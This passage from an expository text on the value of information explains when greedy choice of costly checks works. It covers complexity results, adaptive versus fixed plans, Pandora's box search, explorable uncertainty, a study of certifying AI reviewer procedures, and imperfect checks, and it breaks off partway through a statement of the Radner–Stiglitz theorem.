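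If the condition fails, some checks can be complements. In Krause and Guestrin's example, X and Y are fair coin tosses and Z records whether they differ. Seeing either toss alone gives no information about Z, but seeing both determines it. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives an example with bell-curve distributions, in which the target is the sum of two unknown quantities and some noise. The information gains from learning each quantity alone add up to about 0.406, but learning both gives 0.549, because knowing one part of a sum makes the other part more informative.

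Correlated errors can have an even larger effect. *Equilibrium decisions under partial observation* (2026) gives an example with three channels and a budget that covers two. The first two are equally noisy, but the second has a slightly weaker signal. The third carries no signal, but its noise is almost the same as the second's. A greedy rule selects the first and second channels and obtains 1.81 units of information. The second and third together give about 40.7, because the third can be used to remove nearly all of the second's noise. A rule that discards checks that seem useless on their own would exclude the third channel and miss this pair.

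Krause and Guestrin tested their method on temperature sensors in a research lab and on highway traffic detectors around San Francisco. They compared it with the common practice of repeatedly picking the sensor whose reading is most uncertain given the sensors already chosen. That practice tends to put sensors at the edges of the building, where part of what they measure is of no interest. In the lab, five sensors chosen for information gain predicted regional temperatures better than as many as 20 chosen for uncertainty. On the traffic data, sets picked at random had slightly higher information gain on average than those chosen for uncertainty. Information gain still led to better predictions with a model of the lab that broke the independence condition. These tests are good evidence for using information gain instead of uncertainty, but they don't show how close the greedy sets were to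 the best ones.

Decision value need not be submodular even when errors are unrelated. Krause and Guestrin prove this in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* with a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and two readings, each correct with probability 3/4. Assigning the right label gains 1, assigning the wrong one loses 3, and assigning none gains 0. After one reading, the expected gain from assigning the likelier label is 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0, so one reading alone has no value. Two readings are both right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16, so assigning a label only when they agree has an expected gain of 9/16 − 3 × 1/16 = 6/16. The second reading therefore adds more decision value than the first, although it adds less information.

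A greedy rule based on information gain would choose both readings here, while one based on decision value would choose neither. This is a reason to use information gain as a substitute objective, but it ignores payoffs. For the three projects, it assigns exactly one bit to every check, including the one on C.

Shperberg and Shimony, in *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem*, identify an important case in which decision value does have diminishing returns. The decision maker picks one of several items with independent payoffs. The payoff of the favorite, the item with the highest expected payoff, is either already known or impossible to check. If checks are perfect, the final payoff is the larger of the favorite's expected payoff and the best result among the checked items. Checking one more item raises the expected maximum by less when more items are already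 being checked, so the value of the checks is submodular.

The three projects would meet these conditions if A were impossible to check. They don't because A can be checked, and a low result for A makes the choice between B and C matter. Shperberg and Shimony also prove a weaker result for favorites that can be checked. If the favorite's payoff can never fall below any other item's average, returns diminish among sets that include the favorite. They therefore suggest running the greedy rule twice, once with the favorite in the set and once without, and keeping the better result. The three projects don't meet this payoff condition either, because A can pay 7 while B averages 8.

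Independence matters as well. In another of their examples, the favorite is worth 10 and three other items are each either good or bad, but the number of good ones is always zero or two, so checking two items reveals the third. Checking the first two is worth 1.5 each but 4.75 together, because the decision maker can then take the third item without checking it when it is good and worth 18.

These failures lost little value in a simulation by Shperberg and Shimony, in which a buyer could send bottles to a sommelier before choosing a wine. They built the quality distributions from a data set on white wines. With up to about 20 wines, few enough for a computer to try every set, ordinary greedy rules averaged 99% of the best value after costs. Running the greedy rule twice raised this to 99.3%. The result is encouraging, but the simulation assumed that the wines' qualities were independent,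 and their distributions overlapped heavily, so strong complements were unlikely.

### The limits of computation

The goal is to find the set of checks with the highest value, averaged over the possible results. Both finding the best set and computing the average can be hard. Computer scientists use classes to describe this difficulty, and a seating plan for a dinner helps to explain them.

- **NP** contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. An example is whether any seating plan satisfies all the guests' requests.
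- **#P** (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many seating plans satisfy the requests.
- **PP** contains majority questions, such as whether more than half of all seating plans satisfy the requests.
- **NP^PP** contains questions that combine a search with a majority question. An example is whether the host can seat half of the guests so that most ways of seating the rest satisfy the requests.

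A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that NP^PP-complete problems are much harder than NP-complete ones.

Krause and Guestrin prove that even computing the decision value of a given set of checks is #P-complete for Naive Bayes models. In these models, one hidden cause, such as a disease, produces many readings, such as symptoms, that are independent given the cause. Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a decision in which only one combination of results would justify acting. They set the payoffs so that the value of the checks equals the number of solutions to the puzzle. Computing the value therefore means counting the solutions.

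They also show that no fast method can approximate this value to within any factor unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP can be solved quickly. This is usually less limiting than it sounds, because a decision maker can estimate the value to within any fixed absolute error by simulating enough random results. Simulation fails on the cases in the proof because they combine an enormous payoff with a tiny probability of seeing the results that lead to it.

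For polytrees, which are networks of causes and effects without loops, choosing the best set of checks within a budget is NP^PP-complete, even though updating probabilities after a given set of results is easy. The problem resembles the last dinner question, with the choice of checks in place of the host's seating and the unknown results in place of the other guests. Choosing checks is already this hard with two sensors whose readings depend on each other over time.

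Shperberg and Shimony show that choosing checks within a budget is NP-hard even when the checks are perfect and the items are independent, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space.

### An exact method for chains

The same paper by Krause and Guestrin gives a fast, exact method for chains, in which each input is directly related only to its neighbors. Their example is the temperature in a room at each hour. If a sensor reads the true temperature at noon, the morning readings add no information about the afternoon. The uncertainty about any unread hour therefore depends only on the nearest readings before and after it, so the planner can evaluate the stretches between readings separately.

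The method is a *dynamic program*, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Let $L_{a:b}(k)$ be the highest expected reward from the hours between $a$ and $b$ when the sensor reads both of those hours and has $k$ more readings to use between them. If every reading costs one unit of the budget,

$$L_{a:b}(k) = \max\Big\{L_{a:b}(0),\ \max_{a<j<b}\big[R_j + L_{a:j}(0) + L_{j:b}(k-1)\big]\Big\}.$$

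The first option is to take no more readings. The second is to take the next reading at hour $j$, which earns the reward $R_j$ for knowing that hour exactly. No readings go between $a$ and $j$, and the other $k-1$ are available for the hours between $j$ and $b$. Two imaginary hours mark the start and end of the day. The program calculates $L_{a:b}(0)$ for every pair of hours, then $L_{a:b}(1)$, and so on up to the full budget.

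For $n$ hours and a budget of $B$ readings, this takes about $n^3B/6$ evaluations of expected rewards. With 24 hours and ten readings, that is around 23,000 evaluations, compared with 1,961,256 ways to choose ten hours out of 24. Because the program compares complete plans, it also finds complements that a greedy rule would miss. It requires the total reward to be a sum of rewards for single inputs and each reading to reveal the true state. A version of the program plans readings that depend on earlier results.

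Krause and Guestrin tested the exact method on temperature records covering 19 days. When the budget allowed fewer than about half of the 24 hourly readings, it reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than a greedy rule or evenly spaced readings. With more readings, the greedy choice was almost identical to the best set.

They also used it to decide which questions to ask an expert about the boundaries of certain regions in DNA. After six questions, the exact method had a 25% lower classification error than the greedy rule. But both methods scored about the same on the objective they were maximizing, so it's hard to attribute the difference to better optimization. In a third test, a program had labeled the words in news text as names of people, places and so on, and an expert could correct a few labels. Correcting three words out of 50 raised a standard accuracy score by more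 than five percent. In one sentence, after the expert confirmed that "Simmons" was part of a person's name, the program also corrected its label for the preceding "P."

The test closest to a practical decision used three light sensors in a building with automatic lamps and blinds. Because their readings were related, the exact method didn't apply to all three together. The researchers found the best schedule for one sensor while keeping the other two schedules fixed, then repeated this for each sensor in turn until the result stopped improving. One reading per sensor per day gave nearly the same combination of comfort and energy savings as ten. The researchers estimated that the sensor network could run three times as long without a significant loss.

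### Challenging doubtful constraints

Complements are unavoidable in the Data Validation Problem, which Finnah, Gönsch and Otto introduced in 2025. A factory's records list constraints on which tasks must come before others, but some of these constraints are unnecessary. The planner can pay an expert to examine a constraint and earns a reward if it can be removed. The planner has a fixed budget for these checks and may choose each one after hearing the earlier answers.

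The choice is difficult because some constraints follow from others. Suppose the wiring must go in before the dashboard, and the dashboard before the seats. The wiring must then go in before the seats, so challenging that constraint is pointless until the planner has removed one of the other two. Suppose also that removing either of those saves nothing by itself, but that then removing the constraint between wiring and seats saves 100 hours. Two unrelated constraints would save one hour each, and the budget covers two challenges. If every challenge would succeed, the best plan saves 100 hours, while a greedy rule that looks only at the constraints currently open to challenge saves two. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the greedy rule's share of the best possible saving arbitrarily small.

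Tinguely and van der Heijden (2026) prove in *Approximation and Hardness for the Data Validation Problem* that the difficulty isn't limited to greedy rules. Their result holds even if the planner knows that every challenge will succeed, all challenges use the same amount of the budget, and each reward is either 0 or 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from choosing which challenges to combine.

A good method for this problem would also solve a well-known puzzle, which asks for the group of $k$ people in a social network with the most friendships among them. The proof treats each friendship as a constraint worth 1, which the planner can challenge only after removing constraints worth 0 that belong to the two friends. The planner therefore spends the budget well by choosing a group of people who have many friendships with one another.

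Nobody knows a good fast method for the puzzle, and there are reasons to think that none exists. One is the Almost-Exponential Time Hypothesis, a slightly weaker version of the common assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. If it is true, no polynomial-time method for the Data Validation Problem can guarantee a fixed share of the best reward. The guaranteed share must shrink toward zero almost as fast as an inverse power of the number of tasks. A second result covers methods whose running time grows polynomially with the number of tasks but may grow very fast with the budget $T$. If a tightly connected group hidden in a random network is as hard to find as hypothesized, these methods can't guarantee a share that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

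Tinguely and van der Heijden also give methods that do have guarantees. For each constraint, a computer can quickly find the set of challenges that would remove it, along with whatever stands in the way, using the least budget. Their general method treats each such set as a single item, ranks the items by expected reward per unit of budget, and compares the result with the best single item, much like the repaired greedy rule. It obtains at least $p^T/2T$ of the best expected reward, where $T$ is the budget and $p$ is the lowest nonzero probability that a challenge succeeds. For a budget of ten, this is one part in 20 if every challenge is certain to succeed, but only one part in 20,480 if $p = 0.5$, which is too small to be a useful guarantee. Bundling the challenges is still sensible, because it lets a greedy rule take account of the 100 hours in the factory example.

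### Small and well-structured problems

Hardness results describe how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, so a particular small problem can still be easy. With forty inputs and a budget for at most four checks, there are only 102,091 possible sets, and a computer can try them all if the value of each set is easy to calculate. The formal results for the Data Validation Problem also include a more manageable case. When the records put all tasks in a single line and every challenge is certain to succeed, Tinguely and van der Heijden's algorithm finds the best plan in time that grows very quickly with the budget but only moderately with the number of tasks.

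Structure can help even when a problem is large, as it does for chains. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. It studies the largest factor by which perfect information could multiply a decision maker's expected payoff if the payoffs could be any nonnegative numbers. For a buyer who can't tell a good used car from an equally likely bad one, the factor is two. Deciding whether the factor reaches a given threshold is NP-complete in general, but it takes only polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on how many situations can look the same to the decision maker.

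A greedy rule can do well on a hard problem and fail on an easy one. Choosing wines is NP-hard in general, yet greedy rules came within about 1% of the best value in the tests. The action that needs two good inputs is trivial to analyze, but a greedy rule gains nothing from it. In small problems, evaluating pairs and triples of checks as well as single ones fixes this and takes little computation.

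In larger problems, the value of perfect information is a useful benchmark for a greedy result. For the action with two inputs, perfect information is worth 2.5, while the greedy rule obtains 0. A gap that large is a good reason to look for complements before concluding that nothing is worth checking.

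## Fixing the checks in advance or choosing them one by one

Suppose the decision maker choosing among the three projects can see each result before buying the next check. The best first check is B. If B pays 16, no result for A or C could change the choice, so the decision maker can stop. If B pays 0, the next check is on A, and C is worth checking only if A pays 7. The final choice is always the same as with all three checks, so this plan has their full value of 3.125. It uses 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 checks on average instead of three.

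In an *adaptive policy*, the choice of each check can depend on the results of earlier ones. A *fixed plan* lists all the checks in advance. The *adaptivity gap* is the expected payoff of the best adaptive policy divided by that of the best fixed plan under the same budget. It can't be less than 1, because an adaptive policy can ignore the results and follow the best fixed plan.

Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016) explain in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* that a small gap is useful because the checks in a fixed plan can all run at the same time, while an adaptive policy has to wait for each result. An adaptive policy can also be too large to write down. With 20 yes-or-no checks in a row, it may need a different instruction for each of more than a million sequences of results.

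### A check that says where to look

The gap can be as large as the number of inputs. Suppose one input, the pointer, identifies which of $m$ other inputs matters, with each equally likely. Each of those $m$ inputs is good or bad with equal probability, and all the inputs, including the pointer, are independent. Acting gains 10 if the input that matters is good and loses 10 if it is bad, while doing nothing yields 0. The budget allows two checks.

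The best adaptive policy checks the pointer, then checks the input it points to, and acts only if that input is good. This yields 10 half the time, so the expected payoff is 5.

A fixed plan sets the second check before the pointer is read. If the plan checks the pointer and one other input, it helps only when the pointer points to that input, so its expected payoff is $5/m$. Checking two of the other inputs and not the pointer also gives $5/m$. Both inputs are good with probability 1/4, and acting then has an expected payoff of $20/m$, because the pointer points to one of them with probability $2/m$ and acting breaks even on average otherwise.

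The adaptivity gap is therefore $m$. With 100 inputs besides the pointer, the adaptive policy earns 5 and the best fixed plan earns 0.05. A fixed plan would need all 101 checks to match two adaptive checks. Since the inputs are independent, the gap comes entirely from the structure of the payoff, in which the pointer determines which other input matters to the decision.

To earn the 5, the decision maker has to look two steps ahead as well as adapt. A greedy rule would not start with the pointer, because the pointer has no value on its own and a check on any other input has an immediate value of $5/m$. No second check then adds anything, so the greedy rule also ends with $5/m$.

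Gupta and colleagues give another example of a large gap between fixed and adaptive plans with independent inputs. There are $k$ types of item, with $k$ items of each type, and each item works with probability 1/2. The payoff is 1 if the checks find a working item of every type and 0 otherwise. The budget covers $4k$ checks. The best fixed plan checks four items of each type and succeeds with probability $(15/16)^k$. An adaptive policy moves on to the next type as soon as it finds a working item, so it uses two checks per type on average. With 100 types, the fixed plan succeeds about once in 600 attempts, while the adaptive policy almost always succeeds.

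### When the gap is small

Both examples rely on complements. Gupta and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 3 when the payoff is a monotone submodular function of the working items found. In their example, a company wants to spread an offer through a social network and has a list of email addresses, some of them dead. Once it finds that one of a person's addresses works, a second address for the same person adds little.

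The proof turns an adaptive policy into a fixed plan by running the policy on randomly simulated results. The plan is to make the same checks whatever the real results are. On average, this keeps at least a third of the policy's expected payoff. *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) raised the guaranteed fraction from a third to a half and showed that no larger fraction can be guaranteed in general.

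Restrictions on the final choice can widen the gap again. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, allow any limits on which sets of items one may check and which sets one may then keep, provided that every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. They construct cases with $n$ items in which the gap grows roughly as the square of $\log n$. In these cases, the adaptive policy first checks the items with the largest potential values, then uses the results to decide which smaller ones to pursue. As a general rule, they advise settling high-stakes uncertainties early.

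At the other extreme, adaptivity can have no benefit. *The minimax value of outcome feedback in budget-constrained adaptive sampling* (2026) cites a classical result that choosing measurements adaptively is no more powerful than fixing them in advance for linear problems judged by their worst case, or for linear problems with bell-curve noise. For example, when one estimates an average temperature from sensors with such noise, the remaining uncertainty depends on which sensors one reads but not on what they show, so the readings give no reason to change the plan.

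### Deciding what to check by deciding what to ignore

In the pointer example, all but one of the $m$ inputs turn out to be irrelevant. Guha and Munagala study problems in which every input affects the final objective value, checked or not. For example, every job has to run, and every site has to join the network. They prove that if the inputs are independent, a fixed plan achieves an objective value within a constant factor of the best adaptive policy's. Their results cover ordering jobs on one machine, dividing jobs among identical machines, grouping points around a given number of fixed centers, and connecting points with a short tree.

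The method has three steps:

1. Pretend that the budget pays for removing inputs instead of checking them. Find the affordable set whose removal leaves the cheapest problem, using only the priors for the inputs that remain.
2. Put the removed inputs back and check exactly those.
3. Solve the whole problem with true values for the checked inputs and priors for the rest.

To see why this works for jobs on one machine, let $\text{OPT}$ be the expected cost of the best adaptive policy. Whatever the checks reveal, that policy ends with a set of checked jobs within the budget and schedules the others from their priors. Those unchecked jobs alone cost at least as much as the jobs left after step 1, because step 1 removed the best set within the budget. The jobs left after step 1 therefore cost at most $\text{OPT}$.

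Scheduling only the checked jobs, with their true lengths, also costs at most $\text{OPT}$, since even a scheduler who knew every length would have to run them. The remaining cost comes from jobs in one group delaying jobs in the other. Guha and Munagala show that under the best ordering, these delays add no more than the combined cost of the two separate schedules. The total is therefore at most $2(\text{OPT} + \text{OPT})$, or four times the cost of the best adaptive policy.

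The factor of four depends on step 1 finding the best set to remove, which can take too long. The paper's fast version guarantees a factor of ten and may use three times the budget.

A small example shows how loose such a guarantee can be. Two jobs are known to take 4 and 10 hours, and a third takes either 0 or 16 hours with equal probability. The aim is to minimize the sum of the finishing times, and only one check is allowed. The method checks the 10-hour job because removing it leaves the smallest expected sum for the other two. That job's duration is already known, so the expected sum for all three stays at 38 hours. Checking the uncertain job would reduce it to 33, because that job could then go first if it takes 0 hours and last if it takes 16.

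The method's result is 15% above the best possible, well within the guarantee, yet the check it chooses has no value and the right one is worth 5 hours. The guarantee applies to the total hours and not to the hours saved by checking, so it is a weak reason to trust the method when most of the total is unavoidable. It is more useful when checks can remove most of the total. In one of Guha and Munagala's examples, each of $n$ jobs takes one hour with probability $1/n$ and otherwise no time. With 100 jobs, the expected sum of finishing times is 50.5 hours without checks and at most 1.5 hours if the scheduler checks them all.

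### Hard budgets and average budgets

Unlike a hard budget, an *average budget*, which Guha and Munagala call soft, limits only the expected spending, so a policy may spend more than the budget after some results if it stops early after others. The distinction doesn't matter for a fixed plan, because it always spends the same amount.

For the three projects, the best policy under a hard budget of two checks has a value of 3, the same as checking only B. The adaptive policy has a value of 3.125 and makes 1.75 checks on average, but it makes three checks a quarter of the time, so it is only possible if the budget is an average. An office that makes hundreds of similar decisions a year can treat its budget that way, but an analyst with only one decision to make has to treat it as a hard limit.

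Guha and Munagala extend their guarantee to average budgets by letting the fixed plan spend more. A policy that spends $C$ on average must spend no more than $2C$ at least half the time, or its average would be higher. The guarantee therefore extends to a fixed plan with a budget of $2C$, but it is weaker by another factor of two.

Fixing the checks in advance doesn't work well for every problem. Guha and Munagala describe a clustering problem in which small checks, which use little of the budget, nearly always show that an ideal grouping is available, but occasionally show that large checks are needed to find a good one. An adaptive policy rarely needs the large checks. A fixed plan must include some of them every time or produce a much worse grouping on average, and the gap between the two approaches grows as a power of the problem's size. This gap appears when an unchecked point, whose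 location is uncertain, can serve as the center of a group. If all centers must be at known locations, the gap is again at most a constant.

### Pandora's box

When each check has a price, the decision maker has to decide both what to check next and when to stop. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for boxes with hidden payoffs by giving each one a *reservation value* $z_i$, defined by

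$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_i - z_i, 0)] = c_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the payoff in the box and $c_i$ is the price of opening it. A searcher who already has a payoff of $z_i$ in hand would be indifferent between keeping it and paying to open box $i$, because the expected improvement equals the price.

The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value. The searcher stops when the best payoff found so far is higher than every remaining reservation value, and keeps that payoff. The order is fixed in advance, and only the stopping point depends on the results.

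Suppose checking any of the three projects costs 1 and the decision maker must check a project before funding it. For B, the equation is $(16 - z)/2 = 1$, so $z = 14$.

| Project | Expected payoff | Reservation value | Payoffs capped at the reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 7 or 11 |
| B | 8 | 14 | 0 or 14 |
| C | −11 | 6 | −30 or 6 |

The decision maker opens B first and stops if its payoff is 16. If the payoff is 0, the decision maker opens A and then stops, because even A's low payoff of 7 is above C's reservation value of 6. The expected payoff after costs is 0.5 × 15 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.25 × 5 = 11.5.

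Starting with B is better because a good result makes the second check unnecessary. A looks safer, since it has the higher average, the higher minimum and the smaller spread, but even a payoff of 13 from A would be below B's reservation value. A decision maker who started with A would therefore always open B as well, and that plan earns 11. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) notes that the box that looks safer should also be opened second in an example of Weitzman's, where it is the cheaper one too.

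A later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) uses the last column of the table to turn the problem into one without costs. Capping each payoff at its reservation value lowers the average payoff by exactly the cost of opening the box. The best plan then earns the expected maximum of the capped payoffs, which here is 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.25 × 7 = 11.5, as before.

Weitzman's rule requires independent payoffs, because otherwise one result would change the reservation values of the other boxes. The searcher must know the price of opening each box and the probabilities of its payoffs, keep only one payoff, and have no limit on total spending. Opened and unopened boxes must stay available. If boxes expire at known times, *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives a simple rule that obtains at least half of the best expected payoff.

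The rule also assumes that the searcher can't take an unopened box, although the original example allows funding A unchecked. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that allowing the searcher to do so can change both the order of opening and the stopping rule. Taking a box unopened saves the price of a check but risks a low payoff.

An unopened box is like a certain payoff equal to its average. A is therefore worth a sure 10, and the searcher should not take it while B, which has a reservation value of 14, is unopened. The best policy is to check B, fund it if it pays 16, and otherwise fund A without a check. This earns 12 after costs, 0.5 more than when every project needs a check before funding.

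Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that there is always an optimal policy with at most one reserve box, which the searcher might take unopened, and an initial order for opening other boxes before it. The searcher follows this order and changes it at most once, switching to Weitzman's rule for the remaining boxes after finding a high enough payoff. If no payoff is high enough, the searcher takes the reserve box unopened.

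Finding the best such policy is NP-complete, but good approximations exist. In a simpler approach, the searcher decides in advance which box, if any, to leave unopened, and then applies Weitzman's rule, treating that box as a sure payoff that the searcher can still take. The best plan of this kind always has an expected payoff of at least 80% of the highest possible. Beyhaghi and Cai also give a polynomial-time method that comes within any chosen percentage of the best, but it gets slower as that percentage shrinks.

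### Settling the answer with the fewest checks

Research on *explorable uncertainty* covers the certainty version of the problem, in which each input lies in a known interval and the aim is to settle the answer with the fewest checks. Some cases can't be settled without checking everything, so a limit on the number of checks would be uninformative. Researchers instead use the *competitive ratio*, which compares the number of checks a method makes with the smallest number that would have been enough in hindsight. A ratio of 2 means the method never needs more than twice that number.

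Kahan (1991) introduced the model with problems such as finding the smallest of several uncertain values. Bampis, Dürr and colleagues (2021) report in *Orienting (hyper)graphs under explorable stochastic uncertainty* that Kahan showed that checking inputs in order of their lower limits takes at most one check more than the minimum needed in hindsight. When that minimum is one, the method may need two checks, so its competitive ratio is 2.

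No method without randomness can guarantee a better ratio. Suppose one value lies between 0 and 2 and another between 1 and 3. If the method checks the first and finds 1.5, it has to check the second too. If the second is 2.5, checking it alone would have been enough. If the method instead starts with the second and finds 1.5, it has to check the first too, and if the first is 0.5, checking that one alone would have been enough.

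A *witness set* is a group of inputs that must include at least one member of any sufficient set of checks. When looking for the smallest value, the input with the lowest lower limit forms a witness set with any input whose interval overlaps its own. If both stay unchecked, either could be the smaller, and no other input can be certain to lie below them both. A method that repeatedly checks both members of such a pair makes at most two checks for each unavoidable one, which gives a ratio of 2. The same idea works for sorting and for finding the network with the smallest total weight that connects a set of points.

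Bampis and colleagues prove that the best ratio for finding a single minimum falls to 4/3 if the method knows the distribution of each value and all checks cost the same. The lower limit comes from cases in which, for example, one value is equally likely to be below 1 or between 1 and 2, and two others lie between 1 and 3 but are almost certainly above 2. In hindsight, checking the first value is enough half the time and checking the other two is enough the rest of the time, for an average of 1.5 checks. A method that starts with the first value needs one check or three, and a method that starts with the other two always needs two. Both average 2 checks, which is 4/3 of the hindsight average.

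Predictions can help even if nobody knows how reliable they are. *Learning-Augmented Query Policies* (Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues, 2021) gives methods for finding minima, sorting and building networks. These methods have a ratio of 1.5 when the predictions are right and at most 2 when they are wrong.

Sums are much harder to compare than single values. Suppose one supplier offers to do a job for 50, while another would charge for 20 parts that each cost between 0 and 60. If one part costs 55, checking that part alone proves that the first supplier is cheaper. But if the other 19 parts cost 1 each, a buyer who checks those first needs all 20 checks. *Set Selection under Explorable Stochastic Uncertainty via Covering Techniques* (Megow and Schlöter, 2023) cites a proof that no method without randomness can guarantee a ratio below the number of inputs for comparing sums. The paper's own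 method has a much better guarantee when the values are random. If the sums have no inputs in common and each value is equally likely to fall in either half of its interval, the method makes on average at most four times as many checks as the hindsight average.

The same worst-case limit applies to the knapsack problem when the items have known weights but uncertain profits. Schlöter (2025), in *On the Complexity of Knapsack under Explorable Uncertainty*, shows that it is hard to find the smallest set of checks that would prove which selection is best, even for someone who already knows every profit. The problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could instantly solve any problem in NP. Under a standard assumption, no fast method can guarantee a much better result than checking everything.

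Schlöter gets a positive result by accepting a weaker proof. A polynomial-time method finds a set of checks at most twice as large as the smallest set that proves the exact optimum. These checks reveal a selection with almost the highest possible profit, but they prove only that it reaches about a quarter of the highest possible profit. The method still requires knowing the profits in advance, so an expert who knows them can use it to present a short proof, but a decision maker who doesn't can't use it to choose what to check.

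### The cheapest proof and the cost of finding it

Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, study the difference between fixing checks in advance and choosing them one by one for a team that uses AI models to review another model's answers. The team has a batch of questions and must choose one procedure for all of them: keep the original answers, or use the answers a particular reviewer gives after reading the originals. It can pay for a *key*, the verified answer to one question. It stops when it has a *certificate*, which is enough evidence to guarantee that, whatever the remaining keys are, the chosen procedure gets at most a set number fewer answers right than the best one.

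To decide whether it can stop, the team takes each rival's lead on the questions with known keys and adds the most that rival could gain on the others. If no rival's total exceeds the permitted shortfall, the team can stop. Questions on which all procedures agree never need a key, because they can't affect the comparison.

Finding a certificate can take many more reviews than the certificate itself contains. Suppose a reviewer is 99 correct answers behind the original model with 100 questions left, and the team hasn't seen the reviewer's answers to those questions. The reviewer can overtake only if it is right and the original model is wrong on all 100. A single question on which the reviewer repeats the original answer rules this out, so if there is exactly one such question, buying that review completes the proof. But the team doesn't know which question it is and has to buy 50.5 reviews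 on average to find it. Bui and Mai prove that no valid method can guarantee a lower average in such cases. With $n$ questions left, the smallest certificate contains one review, and the search takes $(n+1)/2$ on average.

The difference was smaller in their experiments, which replayed saved answers from several language models. The first set contained 700 multiple-choice exam questions, and each of four models in turn supplied the original answers. The second set contained 256 questions about small tables of numbers. All reviews were available from the start, and the permitted shortfall was one percentage point. The table gives the average number of keys needed.

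| Order of buying keys | Exam questions | Number tables |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 599.0 | 247.7 |
| Random, disagreements first | 250.2 | 159.2 |
| Best fixed order on separate test data | 239.2 | 159.2 |
| Key expected to reduce entropy most | 250.6 | 154.3 |
| Key expected to reduce rivals' possible leads most | 222.7 | 157.3 |
| Cheapest certificate in hindsight | 145.2 | 118.0 |

Most of the saving over random checking came from starting with disagreements, which the team could see before obtaining any key. The fixed orders, like Weitzman's rule, adapted only when to stop. Choosing each key based on the earlier ones, to reduce rivals' possible leads, saved another 6.9% on the exam questions and 1.2% on the number tables. On the exam questions, the adaptive rule still used about 1.5 times as many keys as the smallest certificate, but some of that excess is unavoidable without hindsight.

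Bui and Mai also tested the chosen procedures on new questions. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 exam questions correctly on their own. When they reviewed a third model's answers, one finished with 762 correct and the other with 813, because the weaker reviewer changed many more right answers to wrong ones. Choosing procedures by their final answers was 2.94 percentage points more accurate on new exam questions than choosing reviewers by their own test scores. Obtaining every key gave about the same accuracy, so the benefit came from judging procedures by their final answers, not from the order of the checks. There was no benefit on the number tables.

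When reviews cost money too, the order of purchases can matter more. Suppose a review costs 1, a key costs 4, and the reviewer agrees with the original answer three times out of four. A team wants to choose between the original answer and the reviewer's on a single question. If it buys the review first, it needs the key only when the two answers differ, so it pays 2 on average, compared with 4 if it starts with the key.

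A certificate shows only how the procedures compare, not how accurate each one is. In a third experiment, two ways of reporting errors in electricity forecasts gave the same figure in 43 of 48 reports. Checking the other five proved that the two were equally accurate on the batch. Checking all 48 showed that each was right only eight times.

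## Checks that can be wrong

Suppose that the check on project B is right with probability $q$, whether B pays 0 or 16. The two payoffs are equally likely beforehand, so after a favorable result B pays 16 with probability $q$ and has an expected payoff of $16q$. The decision maker gives up A, which pays 10 on average, only if $16q$ is more than 10, so $q$ must be above 0.625. Favorable results come half the time, so the value of the check is then

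$$\tfrac12(16q - 10) = 8q - 5.$$

If $q$ is between 0.5 and 0.625, the decision maker takes A whatever the result, and the check is worth nothing.

| Probability that the check is right | B's expected payoff after a favorable result | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 |

To choose between a cheap weak check and an expensive strong one, the decision maker should compare the extra value with the extra cost. Suppose a check with $q = 0.75$ is worth 1.0 and costs 0.3 units of payoff, while one with $q = 0.9$ is worth 2.2 and costs 1.2. The weak check has more value per unit of cost, but the strong one adds 1.2 in value for 0.9 in cost, so it is the better choice for someone who can buy only one. A hard budget of 1.2 covers either the strong check or four weak ones. If the weak checks' errors are independent, the four are worth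 1.96 together, which is less than the strong check's 2.2.

These calculations require knowing $q$, which may be uncertain too, as with reliability ratings for human sources or verification labels in databases. If someone believes a check is right 75% of the time when the true figure is 60%, they will switch to B after a favorable result and lose 0.2 on average by checking.

### Increasing returns

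With $q = 0.6$, one check is worth 0, but two checks with independent errors are worth 0.28. If both results are favorable, the probability that B pays 16 rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and B's expected payoff rises to 11.08, which is 1.08 more than A's. Both results are favorable 26% of the time, so the two checks are worth 0.26 × 1.08, or about 0.28.

| Number of checks with $q = 0.6$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
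|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The increases are uneven because B becomes the favorite only when favorable results outnumber unfavorable ones by at least two. A greedy rule would select none of these checks, since the first has no value on its own.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information often has no value. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate their theorem. It assumes a finite number of possible true states and of possible results, and a number $\theta$ that measures the amount of information, with $\theta = 0$ meaning none. There are two further conditions:

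1. The probability of each result in each state is a differentiable function of $\theta$ at zero.
2. Some optimal rule for choosing an action changes continuously as $\theta$ rises from zero, and at zero it prescribes the same action after every result.

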